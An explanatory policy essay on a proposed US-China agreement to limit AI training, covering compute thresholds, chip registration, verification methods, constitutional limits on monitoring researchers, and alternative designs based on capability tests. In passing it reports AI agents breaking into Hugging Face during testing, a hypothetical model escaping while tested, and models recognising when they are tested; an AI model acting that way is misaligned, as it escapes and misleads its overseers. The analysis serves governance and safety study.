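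Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models. The 16-chip threshold fits the training limits because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, assuming they run at half their top speed, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. A hobbyist could stay below the threshold, but would find it impractical to train a prohibited model that way.

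Those two years would shrink if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is slower than the sixfold fall Ho and colleagues estimate. Even at the slower rate, 16 chips could do in eight months next year what takes them two years today, and in less than three months the year after. The draft therefore also bans research into better general training methods, training spread over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. It allows research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease.

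Members would normally not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries that stay out. If that failed, and a country seemed to be building a superintelligent system, members could take "protective actions", which range from sabotaging its computers to bombing its data centres. Under the draft, force is a last resort and members promise not to retaliate against each other for using it, but a country outside the agreement has made no such promise. If members' intelligence about the country were wrong, or if it had nuclear weapons, using force could be more dangerous than leaving the data centre alone.

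A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to do that. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to test a bomb despite the sanctions that followed.

The agreement would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits once researchers have succeeded for years in making AI systems do what people intend, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can control misuse. A single, internationally monitored project might then develop more capable AI. They leave the details open. Because the Council decides by consensus, either government could keep the limits in place long after the other thought the danger had passed.

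They concede that the United States would lose its lead under the draft and that governments are unwilling to adopt it. They therefore outline a slower path that starts with a joint declaration and secure communication channels. The two governments would then give each other confidential information about their data centres and advance notice of large training runs, and only later accept limits. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 resembles an early step on this path. Neither government has yet promised to announce its companies' training runs.

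### What inspectors would have to establish

Neither government would stop training models just because the other promised to. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 experts to describe what an inspector would need to know. Suppose China declares a data centre and says what its chips are doing. The inspector has to confirm that the chips produced the models and answers China says they did, and that those models pass any tests the agreement requires. The inspector also has to check that the declared work accounts for all the time the chips were running, and that China has no undeclared data centres.

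Inspectors could rule out a secret training run by accounting for enough of a data centre's chip time. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, has a million chip-days available in 100 days. A training run of 10^25 operations uses about 116,000 of them. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 900,000 chip-days, the remaining 100,000 are too few for a secret run of that size. If they can confirm only 800,000, they can't rule one out. With a limit of 10^24 operations, they would have to account for almost 99% of the chip time. They would also have to add up the unexplained time at different sites, because several data centres can share one training run.

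Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers. Each could in principle verify compliance by itself, and a party trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | What it observes | State in 2025 | What people still had to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Records of the chip's own activity | Simple versions common | Designs that both sides trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
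| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips | Could be added to existing chips | The devices, and software to compare the data with the declared work |
| Sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Could be added to existing data centres | Sensors, sealed enclosures, and ways to detect false records |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know | Nearly ready | Safe channels and protection from their own governments |
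| Interviews | What employees say when asked | Nearly ready | Better ways to tell whether they are lying |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants, hacked computers | In use | Ways to convince countries that can't check the evidence themselves |

Network taps and sensors only help if somebody can compare their readings with the declared work. Inspectors could rerun a small part of that work on a separate cluster and check whether they get the same result. Both governments would have to trust this cluster, because it would hold some of their companies' most valuable code. If the inspection system leaked Heron's weights, it would spread the model that the governments were worried about.

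Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, emphasise on-site inspections more. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count its chips and install cameras without waiting for new technology. They could also limit how much data flows between groups of chips. Chips can answer users' questions with a slow outside connection, but they need a fast one to share a large training run. In one example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but only a slow link to everything else. Inspectors could enforce this limit with small changes to existing equipment and without reading the owner's code.

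Another idea is to attach a secure, tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip to check the contents of the chip's memory against the declared work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that security features inside the chips would take two to five years to become good enough to use against a competent government that fears getting caught. That estimate was more than a year old when they wrote in late 2025, and they knew of no significant progress since.

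The two studies reach similar conclusions in different tones. Scher and Thiergart believe countries could probably verify many agreements, even very soon, if they let inspectors in. But they say it is difficult to prove that nobody is doing a large training run, and that most of the verification mechanisms need years of work. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a government could get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers have built working versions and tested them by attacking them. For now, then, an agreement would depend heavily on inspectors, informants and spies.

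The draft agreement borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and gives the suspected country 24 hours to open the site. Oddly, though, the Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely on each country's own intelligence agencies to make up for blocked inspections. The other side would also learn something from a refusal, though perhaps not enough to justify ending the agreement.

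### Checking on researchers

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on training, because experiments can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, which is half the number that the draft agreement would leave unregistered. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers usually need a bigger cluster to find out which are worth using.

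Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and most of them would obey the law. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The number of skilled people will matter less, however, as AI systems do more of the research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any scientists, so it would have few potential whistleblowers. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

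He lists 28 measures that could help but doesn't examine in detail which of them a constitution would allow. In the United States, several would raise problems under the Bill of Rights. The predictions below assume that Congress has made the restricted research a crime.

| Measure | Constitutional difficulty | Likely result in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and safe channels for whistleblowers | Little | Lawful |
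| Interviews with researchers | People may refuse to give answers that could incriminate them | Lawful if voluntary |
| Searches of laboratories, homes and computers | Fourth Amendment | Lawful with consent or a judge's warrant |
| Auditors and monitoring software inside AI companies | Fourth Amendment | Lawful with the company's consent; otherwise uncertain |
| Registering research plans in advance | First Amendment, if officials can refuse | Uncertain |
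| Official review of papers before publication | First Amendment | Unlawful in most cases |

Whistleblower rewards are the easiest to defend, and they have worked elsewhere. The US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more to engineers in China than to those in the US.

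He proposes that an international judge whom the host country has accepted issue warrants for searches. An American judge would almost certainly have to approve a search in the United States as well. Another weakness of short-notice inspections is that countries may not demand them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have had the right to do so for decades, and none has used it.

Scher cites the nuclear industry as a precedent for auditors, since federal inspectors have worked full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But nuclear plants need a licence, and their owners accept the inspectors as a condition of getting one. In 2015 the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four industries as so closely regulated that inspectors need no warrant: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car junkyard. If Congress licensed large AI data centres, it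 could try to make them the fifth. It would have much more trouble justifying monitoring software on the laptop of a professor who has never applied for a licence.

Requiring review of papers before publication would face the strict test for prior restraints, and the dispute would be over ideas rather than unreadable model weights. Congress could avoid some of this difficulty by regulating experiments instead, for example by forbidding certain experiments on registered chips while leaving people free to write about them. That would slow research less than reviewing papers, because readers abroad could try the ideas themselves. Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, so a rule that checks the code AI agents write might survive a legal challenge even if surveillance of their human colleagues would not.

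### A line at 10^26 operations

A limit on training compute can miss frontier models even if compliance is perfectly verified. The American Diffusion Rule of 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and China's draft export rules of October 2026 use the same number as one of their tests. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases considerably fewer. These included some models that advanced the frontier.

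If the Diffusion Rule had still been in force, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a licence. A treaty that banned training runs above 10^26 operations would also have allowed most of those models. It would have restricted American companies less than you would expect from comparing the largest training runs, which might make the treaty easier to negotiate but also less worthwhile.

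The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the news very bad for agreements that depend on checking computing power, and noted that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the largest ones, Mythos and Fable. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and training methods have since become three times as efficient, he wrote, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match its successor. His numbers are guesses, but his reasoning is sound. A threshold of 10^26 operations might still cover the largest models, though on his numbers it would soon stop covering new ones as good as Fable 5.

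### Lower lines and falling lines

Governments could choose a lower threshold. The table shows which models with published estimates each threshold would have covered, and how many chips a developer would need to reach it in 100 days, again assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip.

| Line | Models above it | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Grok 4 | About 12,000 |
| 10^25 | Grok 4, Qwen3-Max | About 1,200 |
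| 10^24 | Grok 4, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B | About 120 |

A lower threshold catches more models but is harder to verify. Intelligence agencies could probably find 12,000 chips, might or might not find 1,200, and would need luck or an informant to find 120. A lower threshold also catches more harmless projects, which Scher and colleagues accept because they think nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous.

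A fixed line becomes weaker every year, so an agreement could instead lower it on a schedule. If the line starts at 10^26 and the treaty divides it by *f* each year, then after *t* years

*line = 10^26 / f^t*

| Years after signing | Line if *f* = 3 | Line if *f* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

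Nobody knows the right value of *f*. If governments choose three but training actually becomes six times as efficient each year, the limit will be eight times too high after three years, and developers will be able to train stronger models than governments meant to allow. If governments choose six and the right value is three, they will ban models weaker than those they originally allowed. A limit that falls sixfold a year would also be so low after three years that a developer could exceed it in 100 days with only about 54 chips. A falling limit can therefore keep up with better training methods for a while, but it eventually becomes too low for inspectors to detect violations. This is the best argument for restricting research as well, which would raise the constitutional problems again.

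The draft agreement's limit of 10^24 operations per training run has probably weakened already. If methods improved sixfold in the year after Scher and colleagues published the draft, a run at the limit can now match one that took 6 × 10^24 operations then, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 used. The agreement's technical body could lower the limit unless the American or Chinese government objected.

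### Measuring the model instead

A limit based on what a model can do would avoid most of these errors. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer one, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so developers would have to pause training at intervals to test the unfinished model. This could work for abilities that develop gradually, but would be risky for any that appear suddenly between two tests. Testing can also be dangerous, as it was in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

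In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that falls somewhere between computing power and ability. It shows how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, so a lower number is better. Under his plan, as Kaplan describes it, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. This would be one way to carry out the slowdown that *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for in September.

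Loss has an advantage over a count of operations because it reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan warns that loss does not reflect the later stages of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Governments would also have to measure loss on the same text, and each would need to inspect the other's companies to verify the reported number.

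Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests also tracking how much AI research AI does by itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with about as much access as its own risk teams. Governments could use these measures to detect that development is speeding up. The measures would make poor treaty limits by themselves, because a company has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as research done by AI.

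Testers can show that a finished model has an ability, but they can't yet prove that it lacks one, and Scher notes that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. Still, tests measure the danger more directly than a count of training operations does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how the developer tested them. Two models trained with the same number of operations can differ in both safeguards and testing.

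### Three possible agreements

Governments could combine these pieces in many ways. Three designs cover most of the range:

- **A training limit.** The United States and China ban runs above 10^25 operations and register all large clusters.
- **A testing rule.** Members make developers put frontier models through agreed tests before publishing the weights, and share the results. Each government decides what to do about a bad result.
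- **A weapons ban.** Members forbid anyone to publish a model that gives a novice substantial help in making listed biological or chemical weapons. Other models remain free.

| Would it prevent this? | Training limit | Testing rule | Weapons ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's owner trains Heron | Yes | No | No |
| Heron escapes while its owner is testing it | Yes, because Heron would not exist | No | No |
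| The owner publishes Heron without testing it | Yes, because Heron would not exist | Yes | Only if Heron has a listed ability |
| Somebody publishes a small model that can help make a listed virus | No | No, unless the rule covers small models | Yes |
| Somebody copies a model published last year | No | No | No |

Only the training limit would affect models that companies keep to themselves, since a rule about publishing weights would not apply to them. These models can be well ahead of those the public sees. The charts that Kaplan published include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the charts, describes the November model as a significant step up from Anthropic's best released model.

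The training limit also requires the most from its members. The United States and China would have to open their data centres to each other, and the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines would have to help track them. France and other countries that are behind in AI would need to join before they caught up. The United States and China would also want verification technology that engineers have not finished building.

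A testing rule needs fewer inspectors, because nobody can publish a model in secret. Anyone could download the weights, compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the file the testers received, and repeat the tests. This would be much harder for a closed model, since outsiders can't see whether the model that answers their questions is the one that passed. But if a developer breaks the rule, other countries find out only once the weights are public, when they can punish the developer but can't undo the release.

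The rule would have to cover the countries whose developers publish the strongest open-weight models, currently China above all, then the United States and France. China's companies already register models with the government, and the US government already tests closed models, so both countries have existing practices to build on. The main weakness is that a government could allow publication even after a terrible test result. In the United States, a requirement to wait for the tests would also need deadlines and court review, as a licence would.

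The weapons ban closes that gap for a small number of abilities. It needs the same countries and the same tests, but burdens developers less. It is also the design that best fits what American lawyers think a court might accept and what some Chinese scholars have proposed. The ban depends heavily on the tests, which would have to include attempts to restore abilities that the developer had removed, and cover small biology models that fall far below any limit on training compute. If the testers missed an ability, every member might comply and still allow the release of a dangerous model.

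### Models that are already public

None of these agreements could recall published weights, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge about their own draft. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10^24 operations to train, and many of their owners had released the weights. The draft lets people keep using these models and bans only further training that takes more than 10^23 operations. That limit would prevent a major upgrade, but removing a model's refusals takes far fewer operations.

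A chip register could make some of these models harder to run unnoticed. The draft counts a cluster as large if it has more memory than 16 H100s (1.28 terabytes). Kimi K3's compressed weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so holding the whole model in the chips' memory would require a registered cluster, and inspectors could ask what the cluster was for. Smaller models, which have tended to match the frontier within about a year, would still run on unregistered machines.
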